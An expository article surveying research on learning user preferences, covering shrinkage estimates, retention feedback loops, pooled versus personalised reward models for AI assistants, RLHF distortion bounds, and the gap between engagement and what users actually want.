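Under the normal prior, the pull towards the average doubles when a reading is twice as far from it. Under the double exponential prior, the pull levels off at about one hour, much as it would with a limited translation rule. Under the Cauchy prior, the pull weakens as the reading moves further out, until the group average has almost no effect. Both heavy-tailed priors shrink readings close to the average slightly more than the normal prior does.

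The same guesses can come from a judgement about which errors matter most. If a designer multiplies each squared error by a weight w(t) that is larger for people further from the average, the best guess becomes

E[w(t) × t] / E[w(t)]

where E means the expected value given the data. Pericchi and Perez show that a suitable weight, combined with a normal prior, gives exactly the guess that the Cauchy prior gives. A designer can therefore justify weaker shrinkage for extreme readings by arguing that unusual people are more common than a bell curve implies, or by arguing that mistakes about them are more costly. The second argument resembles the case for giving unusual users more weight when training a recommender.

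Many extreme readings, however, are noise. Two visitors may both have a reading of 8 hours, one because she loves shipyards and the other because he was helping his daughter with a school project. If the site has nothing else to tell them apart, it must make the same guess for both, and raising that guess to suit her makes it worse for him. The break-even formula doesn't help, because it depends on the true preference t, which the site doesn't know. If the prior is right, ordinary shrinkage gives the guess that is best on average across everyone with that reading.

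The players with the most extreme starts show both how leaning on the average helps and how it fails. The table compares ordinary shrinkage with the stricter limited translation rule and with the Cauchy prior.

| Player | First 45 attempts | Rest of season | Ordinary shrinkage | Limited translation | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .346 | .290 | .351 | .314 |
| Robinson | .378 | .298 | .286 | .329 | .301 |
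| Howard | .356 | .276 | .281 | .308 | .291 |
| Munson | .178 | .316 | .244 | .218 | .238 |
| Alvis | .156 | .200 | .239 | .194 | .226 |

Limited translation gave much better forecasts for Clemente and Alvis, who were far from the average, and worse ones for the other three. Munson had the largest error under every method. His slow start was bad luck, so the cap on shrinkage made his error larger than ordinary shrinkage did. Over all 18 players, the stricter cap cut the total squared error to about a third of the raw figure, compared with 29 percent for ordinary shrinkage. A looser cap did better than either, at 26 percent, but nobody could have known that before the season ended.

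The Cauchy prior did better than ordinary shrinkage for three of these five players and slightly worse for Howard and Munson. Over the whole group, its squared error was 5 percent lower. Two more elaborate models, which also estimate how spread out the players are, cut the error by 7 percent. These results suggest that protecting exceptional people need not make estimates worse for the group as a whole, but the support for this is thin. One of the two models put Clemente at .291, almost the same as ordinary shrinkage did, although its 80 percent prediction interval included his later average and the interval from ordinary shrinkage did not. The normal prior did slightly better on two standard scores for comparing models, but the margins were far too small to show which prior is better. The data also cover only 18 players from one season, in a sample that Efron and Morris chose to include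 an outlier.

How far to trust an extreme reading of someone's preferences depends on how common such preferences are compared with how often such readings are wrong. Goel and colleagues found that unpopular choices in films and music are concentrated in particular people far more than chance would produce, which is some evidence that extreme tastes are more common than a model of independent choices implies. A site can often check a reading easily by getting another one. If someone searches for dry docks again a month later, a school project becomes a much less likely explanation.

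### When badly served users leave

So far, the group of users has stayed the same whatever the site guesses. In practice, people who get poor results may stop using a service, which leaves it with less data about people like them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) analyses how this affects a system that its developers keep retraining on the remaining users.

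In their model, users belong to groups, and the system's developers don't know who belongs to which. Each round follows the rule

users next round = users now × retention(loss) + new arrivals

separately for each group. Loss measures how badly the system serves the group, and retention is the share who stay, which falls as loss rises. The developers then retrain the system to minimise average loss over the current users. Most machine learning has this objective, including the usual training of reward models.

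One of their examples fits the port city. Museum lovers sit at −1 on a line and shipyard lovers at +1, and the site offers everyone the same itinerary, at a point θ on that line. A user's loss is her squared distance from θ, and the share of each group that stays is exp(−loss). With equal numbers in both groups, the average loss is smallest at θ = 0, where each group has a loss of 1 and 37 percent of its users stay for the next round.

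This balance is unstable. If a few more museum lovers happen to arrive one week, the best θ moves slightly towards −1. More museum lovers then stay because they are better served, and more shipyard lovers leave. A small imbalance grows by about 10 percent per round. Although neither group started with an advantage, θ eventually approaches −1, where the shipyard lovers' loss is 4 and only about 2 percent of them stay from one round to the next. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an even balance becomes unstable whenever improving results for one group harms the others enough, relative to how readily people leave. They also simulated a classification task in which two groups started equal in size and about equally well served. After 500 rounds, one group had almost disappeared from the data.

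They then tested the idea on people, using a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained versions of it on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and standard American English, mixed in five different proportions. Crowd workers retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with one version's help, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. A live test over many rounds would have cost too much, so the researchers used the 1,000 responses they collected to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink.

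The alternative to minimising average loss is to minimise the loss of the worst-served group:

choose θ to minimise the maximum over groups k of R(k, θ)

where R(k, θ) is the average loss of group k. Because the developers don't know the groups, Hashimoto and colleagues use a substitute called distributionally robust optimization. It considers every way of reweighting the data within a set limit and minimises the loss under the worst of them. In practice the training procedure ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess of the rest. If four users have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 and the threshold is 2, the first three count for nothing and the fourth counts for 9.

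In the autocomplete test, this raised median satisfaction among users of the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share who said they would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. Users of the majority dialect became slightly less satisfied. Comments from the workers suggest a reason for the gain. They valued correct completions of slang more than completions of common words, whereas the training objective counted every word equally. These results support the claim that the training objective affects who wants to stay. They are weaker evidence about who would actually leave, since the workers were retyping other people's tweets and only reported whether they would keep using the system.

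The method needs a lower limit on the size of the groups it protects. If the developers set it at 10 percent, a group that makes up 1 percent of users has no guarantee. If they lower the limit, the worst case can depend on fewer badly predicted examples, including users whose data are wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that bad data can easily look like a minority group, which is the baseball objection applied to a whole group. They left open whether one method could protect unknown groups and also resist outliers.

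Even a perfect worst-group objective would produce one itinerary for everyone. In the port city, it would keep θ near 0 no matter how few users loved shipyards. A stop halfway between an art museum and a shipyard, perhaps a maritime museum, would make the losses more equal, but the shipyard user still wouldn't get to see a shipyard.

When developers know the groups, they can directly minimise the largest average group loss. This method is called group distributionally robust optimization, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) derives it as a special case of a more general problem. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) criticises the version used when the groups are unknown, because its worst case may come from data corruptions unrelated to the groups. Researchers are still studying the conflict with outliers, as in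 *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025).

*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) proves that when competing services learn only from the users who choose them, training can settle into a state where each is overspecialised, serving its own users well but other people badly. The shipyard user might then be happy on a site for industrial tourism, but the general travel site would never learn to serve her. The paper proposes that services probe one another's models, which gives each some information about people outside its user base.

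*Stay or Stray* (2026) returns to a single recommender with two groups of users and proves a sufficient, but not necessary, condition for both groups to stay. Roughly, the features that the recommender uses must separate the groups clearly, even as their sizes change. When this condition holds, the recommender can tell the groups apart and serve each accordingly, so it doesn't have to compromise between them.

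## What one reward model learns from many different people

A recommender can serve museum lovers and shipyard lovers separately if its data distinguish them. The reward models used to train assistants usually can't, because developers pool many judges' comparisons without including who made each one. The model learns one score per response, as though a single person had made every comparison. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this imaginary person a "mythical user". If the judges disagree, the mythical user's preferences may be quite different from the average judge's.

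Suppose judges compare two itineraries, A with museums and B with shipyards, and each judge's satisfaction, or utility, runs from 0 to 1. For 70 percent of the judges, A has a utility of 0.1 and B has a utility of 0. For the other 30 percent, A has a utility of 0 and B has a utility of 1.0. Average utility is then 0.07 for A and 0.30 for B.

The judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with each difference in utility multiplied by β. Gölz and colleagues call β the temperature, although choices become more consistent as it rises. If β is 10, the museum lovers' difference of 0.1 counts as 1, so they pick A 73 percent of the time. The shipyard lovers' difference counts as 10, so they almost never pick A. A therefore wins about 51 percent of all comparisons (0.70 × 0.73). The reward model scores A slightly above B, so an assistant trained to maximise that score will offer museums.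 A single person with the group's average utilities would pick B 91 percent of the time.

The result depends on β. When β is 1, the museum lovers choose almost at random, the shipyard lovers still pick B 73 percent of the time, and B wins 55 percent of comparisons. When β is very large, everyone always picks their favourite and A wins 70 percent. Comparisons can be used to measure how much people care only because those with weak preferences sometimes pick the option they like less. Once someone picks the same option nearly every time, caring more barely changes their choices.

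An even split between users' preferences causes a different problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one.

According to this 2026 paper, a single reward model gives the two answers nearly equal scores and so satisfies neither user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer the other. If the developer's system treats everyone alike, it must disappoint either 49 percent of people every time or everyone about half the time.

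### A reward model as a vote count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judge's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the judge is, what instructions they had or how carefully they read. They proved that if judges compare every pair of options equally often, and there are enough comparisons, a pooled reward model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count here is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

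Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 percent of judges rank museums first, shipyards second and shopping third, while 40 percent rank shipyards first, shopping second and museums third. If everyone picks the option they rank higher, the results are:

| | Wins against museums | Wins against shipyards | Wins against shopping | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museums | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
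| Shipyards | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Shopping | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model puts shipyards first, although 60 percent of the judges prefer museums. If developers had left shopping out of the comparisons, museums would have come first. An itinerary's score therefore depends partly on which other itineraries the judges saw.

Borda count uses only an option's position in each person's ranking, so it gives little weight to strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Information about the grant loses most comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. The researchers add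 that giving full weight to strong feelings risks catering to the people with the most extreme preferences.

Ordinary preference learning is guaranteed to rank options by average utility if people's utilities scatter around the average independently and in the same way for every option. Advice about the Pell Grant breaks this condition because its value varies much more from person to person than that of other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that turns such comparisons into one fixed ranking can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data. Judges may also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of Borda count.

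Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a variance σ² for each response, and predicts choices with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A large variance means that people disagree about a response in ways its text doesn't explain. A second version divides the scale into fixed steps and learns a probability for each.

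In their 2023 experiments, the researchers combined a set of comparisons in which judges had chosen the more helpful response with a set in which they had chosen the less harmful one. The model received no label showing which set a comparison came from. The mean-and-variance version detected this hidden context, as the responses themselves explained only 53 percent of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89 percent on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data.

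The researchers also tested whether distributional models could help against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of these prompts. The two distributional models did worse when the researchers ranked answers by mean score, at 31 and 32 percent. Ranking answers by the bottom end of their score range reduced the rates to 20 and 13 percent, and accuracy on harmless prompts fell by two percentage points at most.

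For the port city, developers could see from a wide range of scores that people disagree about shipyards, but the assistant couldn't use that range to identify which kind of person is asking. Using the bottom of the range would make the ranking worse for the shipyard user, since most visitors give shipyards a low score.

### How much a shared model can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the cost of pooling with a ratio they call distortion:

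distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of what the trained model produces

Distortion is a worst-case ratio over all possible populations, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the museum and shipyard example, the ratio is 0.30/0.07, or about 4.3.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

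(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. For large β this is close to β/2, so it is about 5 when β is 10.

The proof uses a population whose best option can't be identified from comparisons. Suppose a city has many possible itineraries. About 4.8 percent of visitors value the shipyard itinerary at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value it at 0 and all others at 0.01. With β at 10, visitors' choices split evenly between any two itineraries, so no amount of data can distinguish the shipyard itinerary from the others. Yet its average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other.

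The factor of five comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. At this β, a preference of 0.01 raises a person's chance of picking their favourite from 50 to 52.5 percent. If the chance kept rising at that rate, a preference of 1 would add 250 percentage points, but it can add only 50.

The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does worse than this minimum. When training doesn't limit how far the assistant can move from its starting model, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least about β for large β, and at most the square of the formula above, which is 25 when β is 10. Nash learning from human feedback matches the minimum exactly. It uses no scores and looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. It would still choose museums in the two-itinerary example, because museums win 51 percent of the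 time.

Gölz and colleagues suppose that people pick the worst possible response over the best in one out of every hundred comparisons. β is then about 4.6, and the guarantee for Nash learning is about 2.34.

In practice, training keeps an assistant close to its starting model, also called the reference model. Under such a limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. The following example puts numbers into the proof to show why. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone values a chartered boat tour at 1, museums at 0.1 and shipyards at 0, while three people in 10,000 value shipyards at 1 and everything else at 0.

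Suppose also that judges nearly always compare museums and shipyards with the boat tour rather than with each other. The boat tour wins almost every time, but shipyards beat it slightly more often than museums do (0.035 percent of comparisons versus 0.027 percent) because the three enthusiasts pick shipyards whenever they can. The reward model therefore ranks the boat tour first, shipyards second and museums last.

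This ranking does no harm if the assistant can offer the boat tour. But if the reference model almost never suggests boat tours and the assistant must stay close to that model, training can only shift the assistant between museums and shipyards. RLHF shifts it to shipyards, which give an average utility of 0.0003, although museums would have given 0.1. A pooled reward model can therefore serve a majority badly as well as a minority. Nash learning avoids this error by comparing shipyards directly with museums.

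This example requires a large mismatch between the options judges compare and the options the reference model produces. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to that mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They studied a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards and found that, in a representative case, its distortion grows in proportion to β times a measure of the mismatch. With no mismatch, the distortion is within a constant factor of the minimum. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down merely because users differ. The mismatch matters in practice when developers reuse comparisons of other models' outputs.

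These results all assume that utilities are comparable between people, that the goal is to maximise average utility, and that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β. They also consider one prompt at a time, so the model can't learn about one request from another. The bounds describe the worst possible populations, and real ones may lose much less. If each person supplies several comparisons, the lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning, but it might not apply to a method that looks for patterns in one person's answers.

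Another assumption is that everyone gets the same response, or the same random mix of responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) drop it in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. If half of all visitors want only museums and half want only shipyards, any policy that treats them all alike has an average utility of 0.5, while one that uses each visitor's type achieves 1. Their method uses visible information, such as account settings, to place users in groups that developers define in advance, and it extends the earlier guarantee to every group at once. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the assistant is allowed to offer, the group's distortion approaches 1.

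They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. But smaller groups need more data, and the guarantee can't improve if the visible information is unrelated to taste. An account setting that recorded the shipyard user's age and language would probably not help her.

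### The argument for personal preferences

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop training on pooled preferences, starting from the premise that many disagreements between judges are legitimate. Some people who ask about a technical idea want a short definition and others want examples, and neither group is mistaken. Treating their disagreement as noise discards information about what they want. This is hard to dispute for matters of style, but judges also make careless choices, and a single comparison doesn't show whether a disagreement reflects carelessness or a real difference in preference.

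The next premise is that no way of combining preferences is neutral. Gârbacea cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions together, but acknowledges that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to reward models. The premise holds without the theorem because Borda count and average utility favour different people. Personalisation isn't neutral either, because someone has to decide which behaviours may vary from user to user.

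Gârbacea argues that pooling harms the same people repeatedly. If 60 percent of judges like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct. A user in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a poor fit on all three. The number of such users depends on how strongly tastes correlate.

Another premise of the argument for personalisation is that the judges don't represent the users. A few thousand people, mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, supply comparisons for models that serve billions. This is as much a reason to recruit a wider range of judges as it is to personalise. But even a perfectly representative sample of visitors would favour museums, so better recruitment wouldn't help a user who wants to see a shipyard.

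The last premise is that personalisation is feasible and helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. As evidence, Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. However, according to *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), LaMP supplies each user's history but no comparisons made by that user. The gains suggest that a person's past texts are useful, but they don't show that developers can learn a separate reward for each person.

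### The argument for a shared model

A shared model can still respond differently to different people, because the reward model scores a response together with its prompt. If the shipyard user writes that she wants to see working shipyards, her preference is no longer hidden context. Nearly any judge who reads that prompt will prefer the shipyard itinerary, so the same reward model can rank shipyards first for her prompt and museums first when the request doesn't mention shipyards.

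Gârbacea replies that prompts change surface behaviour more easily than underlying reasoning, and that users shouldn't have to keep engineering them. Yang and colleagues found that performance drops with long lists of requirements, which supports the second point. People also can't ask for something better unless they know it's available, and a user who has only seen museum itineraries may be satisfied with them.

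A second argument for sharing is that there is little data about any one person. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that a population model can draw on every judge's comparisons, whereas a personal model of a new user has only a handful. Barreto and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically. A model that distinguishes between users gains nothing when everyone has the same preferences, and it generally needs more data to reach the same accuracy. If people disagree, however, it can achieve a lower error than any shared model, given enough training data.

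Some behaviour should also stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, format and level of detail vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety don't vary. The shipyard user should be able to replace every museum in her itinerary, but she should be warned that a yard is closed to visitors whatever her tastes.

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a reward model that its developers had trained for safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' comparisons. It became better at predicting the preferences of two sets of simulated users, but its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell substantially, by up to 20 percent. With comparisons made by real people, who disagreed less, neither its predictions nor its test scores changed much. The loss in safety and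 reasoning, a "personalization tax", counts against the claim that personalisation makes nobody worse off, at least when developers retrain the whole model for each person.

### Fitting a reward to one person

Most recent methods therefore share the bulk of the model and learn only a few numbers per user. Barreto and colleagues have the model calculate a list of features for each response, then score it for user h with

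reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Each φ is a feature of the response, and each w is the weight that user h gives it. This is matrix factorization, except that the model calculates an item's feature values from its text, so it can score an itinerary that nobody has rated. For a new user, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights.

Suppose one feature measures high culture and another heavy industry. A museum itinerary might have the values 0.9 and 0.1, and a shipyard itinerary 0.2 and 0.9. A typical visitor who gives the features weights of 2 and 0.5 would score the museum itinerary 1.85 and the shipyard itinerary 0.85. The shipyard user, with weights of 0.2 and 3, would score them 0.48 and 2.74.

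The researchers tested the method on simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model had to discover useful features itself. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 people it had not trained on, it correctly predicted about 70 percent of their other choices. Refitting the weights on an ordinary reward model's features gave no clear benefit, which suggests that pooled training had already discarded the information that distinguished people. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance, though current models are much more capable.

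These 500 people were new to the model, but their tastes were new combinations of the same 13 likes and dislikes. A person who cares about something that no judge in the training data cared about is a harder case. If all the judges were indifferent to heavy industry, nothing in training would lead the model to learn a feature for it, and no choice of weights could express the shipyard user's taste. The mathematical analysis is consistent with this. With a fixed number of judges, collecting more comparisons from each can't eliminate the error for new users, but recruiting more judges can.

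Dong and colleagues compared eight methods of learning preferences, partly on a dataset in which eight existing reward models stand in for people. One of these simulated users had unusual tastes and agreed with the majority on only 33 percent of comparisons. A standard reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate model trained only on the user's own comparisons succeeded. A method that combined personal and shared learning had the best average accuracy but succeeded only in part for this user, so the average did not show that sharing worked less well for the person least like the others.

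New users in the same study supplied between 30 and 300 comparisons. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the standard model. Group preference optimization trains a model to predict people's choices from a few of their earlier ones. It came close to the accuracy of individual models trained on about 100,000 comparisons. But simulated users are perfectly consistent, so a few examples reveal more about them than about a real person.

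Results for real people are less encouraging. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and shrink both. They used two large sets of human comparisons, PRISM and Community Alignment. For 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the method raised accuracy from 64 to 67 percent. All of the gain came from the shared part, since setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

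The researchers then fitted deviations for 60 people the model had not trained on. With five comparisons each, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the shared part alone. With more comparisons the difference disappeared, but the personal fit was never more accurate. Another method, LoRe, did worse than the original reward model on the same data. Its developers had published higher figures, but they told Eldagla and colleagues that a software bug had affected those.

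A failure to find personal tastes could mean that the method can't detect them. To check this, the researchers created 60 artificial users with strongly opposed preferences. Personal weights predicted these users' choices 91 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a single shared set. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data also raised accuracy, from 54 to 83 percent. The method can therefore find strong personal tastes that it can represent. It may have missed weaker tastes, or ones that show up only for certain prompts. For example, comparisons of recipes and cover letters would not reveal the shipyard user's preferences about shipyards.

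*Rethinking Personalized Generation* provides similar evidence from a different task, in which personalised reward models picked the best of 64 candidate texts for each user. Giving each user the settings fitted to someone else changed the results by at most 0.0008 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap, so the personalised settings had almost no effect on what each user received.

Reward models seem to have room to improve at judging responses by the needs of a particular user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests this ability, and the best frontier model on it, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76 percent accuracy in every domain. A judge with full information about the user's requirements would be nearly perfect. Larger models weren't always better, and in one family a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than a 7-billion-parameter one in all three domains.

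Several 2026 methods try to learn more from a few comparisons. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts known users into clusters and uses the typical member of each as a prior for newcomers, which amounts to shrinkage towards a smaller group. *PerSPL* learns a rough model from a user's own comparisons, uses it to predict how that user would label a large shared pool of responses, and trains on those labels too. Both depend on the first guess. If a newcomer resembles none of the clusters, or the rough model has missed an unusual taste, the extra training can reinforce the mistake.

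How much data counts as "few" varies. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) sets aside 50 comparisons for each new user in its test on summaries of Reddit posts. Someone who wants a weekend itinerary is unlikely to make that many comparisons first.

Researchers also have to decide whose results to examine. *PAFO* (2026), which aims to make personalised reward models fairer to minorities, uses simulated users and calculates how often the others agree with each user's choices. In one of its datasets, it treats the 15 percent of users with the lowest agreement as the minority. This method identifies people who differ from others on most things, so it would place the shipyard user in the majority.

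## Extrapolating from behaviour versus learning what a person wants

People use the word "extrapolation" for three different inferences about a user. The first is from other people's wishes to hers: most visitors to the port city wanted museums, so she probably does too. The second is from her past to her future: she toured a shipyard on her last trip, so she will want to see one on this trip too. The third is from what she wants now to what she would want if she were better informed. She might drop a shipyard from her plans if she knew it had closed. An assistant could get this third inference wrong even if it knew exactly what she wants now, so it is a separate problem.

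The other two inferences use records of behaviour, either other people's or the user's own. The first can fail because other people may not share her preference, and the second because her past behaviour may not have reflected it.

### Two users with the same cues

The travel site in the shrinkage example had to make the same guess for two visitors with identical readings, although one loved shipyards and the other was only helping with a school project. The general case against relying on typical behaviour takes four steps:

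1. The assistant has only certain cues about a user, such as the words of her request, her account settings and her past searches.
2. Two users can give the same cues and want opposite things.
3. Any rule based on those cues gives both users the same output, or the same random mix of outputs.
4. If no single output suits both users, the rule fails at least one of them.

A more capable model or more data about other people would not change this conclusion. In the earlier calculation, 62.5 percent of visitors who had asked about dry docks wanted shipyards. The most accurate rule offers shipyards to all of them and is wrong for 37.5 percent. Records of another million visitors would make the 62.5 percent estimate more precise, but the rule would still be wrong for the same share of people.

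Those people are hard to identify in advance. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that adding one data point can completely change a rule learned from data, and that each rule has its own, often unpredictable, exceptions. It argues that when a mistake could do serious harm, a decision-maker should not presume that the rule suits the person, and that the person need not first prove it wrong. How much care the decision-maker owes depends on how individualised and uncertain the decision is, and on how much harm it could do. A wasted weekend does little harm, so this argument has more force in medicine or law than in travel.

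The problem described in the four steps can sometimes be avoided. An itinerary with a shipyard on Saturday and a museum on Sunday might please both a shipyard lover and a museum lover, though this stops working when users differ on many details. The assistant can also ask a question to get a new cue. Richer records make exact matches between users rarer, but the problem can arise without an exact match. If two users' records differ only in their taste in films and recipes, and those tastes are unrelated to shipyards, the best guess about shipyards is still the same for both.

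### Which evidence can move the estimate

One objection is that all learning extrapolates. Someone who has toured shipyards in two other cities might not want to see a third, so even a prediction based entirely on her own choices goes beyond the evidence. A program that learns from her choices also usually starts with a prior based on other people.

Both points are correct, but the methods still differ in whether evidence produced by this user's preference can change the estimate, and whether, with enough of that evidence, the estimate converges on what she wants.

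In the earlier example, the average visitor wants 2 hours at the docks and the shipyard user wants 8. One program estimates her wish from the average for people of her age and country. If that average is also 2, its estimate will still be 2 after it records a million more visitors, and would be 2 even if she hated ships. Another program starts at 2 and adjusts its estimate using readings of her own interest. Its typical estimate reaches 7.4 hours after nine independent readings, as the shrinkage calculation showed, and would have moved towards zero if she had wanted no time at the docks.

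Collaborative filtering falls between extrapolating from behaviour and learning what a person wants. It uses the shipyard user's own ratings to choose which other users' tastes to base its forecast on, but it would make the same forecast for someone who gave the same ratings and found shipyard tours dull. A rating of a shipyard tour would correct the forecast, but more restaurant ratings might not.

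A user's own choices can also reveal her favourite option without showing how she ranks the others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) analyses an observer who watches someone still finding out what suits them. If the observer assumes only that the person's choices become, on average, nearly as good as the best available, the observer can work out the person's favourite action in each situation, but in general nothing else about their preferences. Once the shipyard user goes straight to the shipyard in every city, her record no longer shows whether she would prefer a lighthouse or a fish market on a day when the yard is shut. To learn that, the observer needs a stronger assumption, such as the exponential rule described earlier, under which people sometimes choose their second or third favourite.

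### The inversion problem

A program can learn entirely from one person's data and still misjudge what that person wants. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It reliably keeps him supplied with milk. But he can't resist Doritos, and used to limit himself by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders larger ones. It predicts accurately what he will eat, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

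In an inversion problem, the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that the data don't measure directly, so the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to that state. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to sonar. A submarine commander can't interpret the time an echo takes to return without a theory of how sound travels through water. Interpreting clicks also requires a theory, but this is easy to overlook because their meaning seems obvious.

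Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models, which predict behaviour from assumptions about beliefs and goals, from inverse models, which infer beliefs and goals from behaviour. Forward models can become very accurate. Ho and Griffiths describe a neural network that learned from people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles and predicted such choices better than every existing psychological theory. But a forecast of how often people will take a gamble doesn't show whether they will be glad they did.

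Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite an audit of two Facebook programs as evidence from a real service. Feed ranks posts from a user's existing friends by how likely the user is to engage with them. For white users in the United States, it ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, and the reverse held for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. The difference remained after the auditors accounted for users' interest in the content, but when asked directly, users valued posts from both groups about equally.

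The likely explanation is that people scroll through posts without much thought, and Feed learned from those automatic reactions. The auditors didn't find the same pattern in the program that suggests new friends, where users choose more carefully. In a laboratory version of a recommender, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results are consistent with each other, though the laboratory task was much simpler than using Facebook.

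Kleinberg and Mullainathan define a preference as what someone would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Their definition is a small step towards what a person would want under better conditions, but it only supposes that the person thinks more carefully, not that they know more.

They suggest two partial remedies. A designer can compare behaviours that need different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. When they differ, clicks are probably a poor guide to what the user wants. A company can also survey a small sample of users about what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to similar users. For example, it might find that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind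 less.

The survey remedy still extrapolates from other people, because the program now uses typical people to interpret this user's behaviour as well as to predict it. The pantry would hold back large bags of Doritos even from a 50-year-old who is perfectly content with them.

### Long sessions and little satisfaction

In an earlier model, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, worked out what happens when a well-meaning platform treats time spent as a sign of satisfaction. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, such as a short video, the impulsive side moves straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still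 wants more. Time spent elsewhere would be worth W per item. For a user who visits the platform at all, this gives

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time when the reflective side is still interested, and the second covers the time when the user stays only on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If the benefit would be negative, the reflective side keeps the user away altogether.

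Suppose a site shows travel videos with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos that hold her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish videos | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish videos | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A site that records only the length of visits can't distinguish the second row from the fourth, because in both cases it changed the videos and visits doubled. If it makes the videos in the fourth row even slightly harder to stop watching, the user quits, although her visits had been getting longer until then. This could explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

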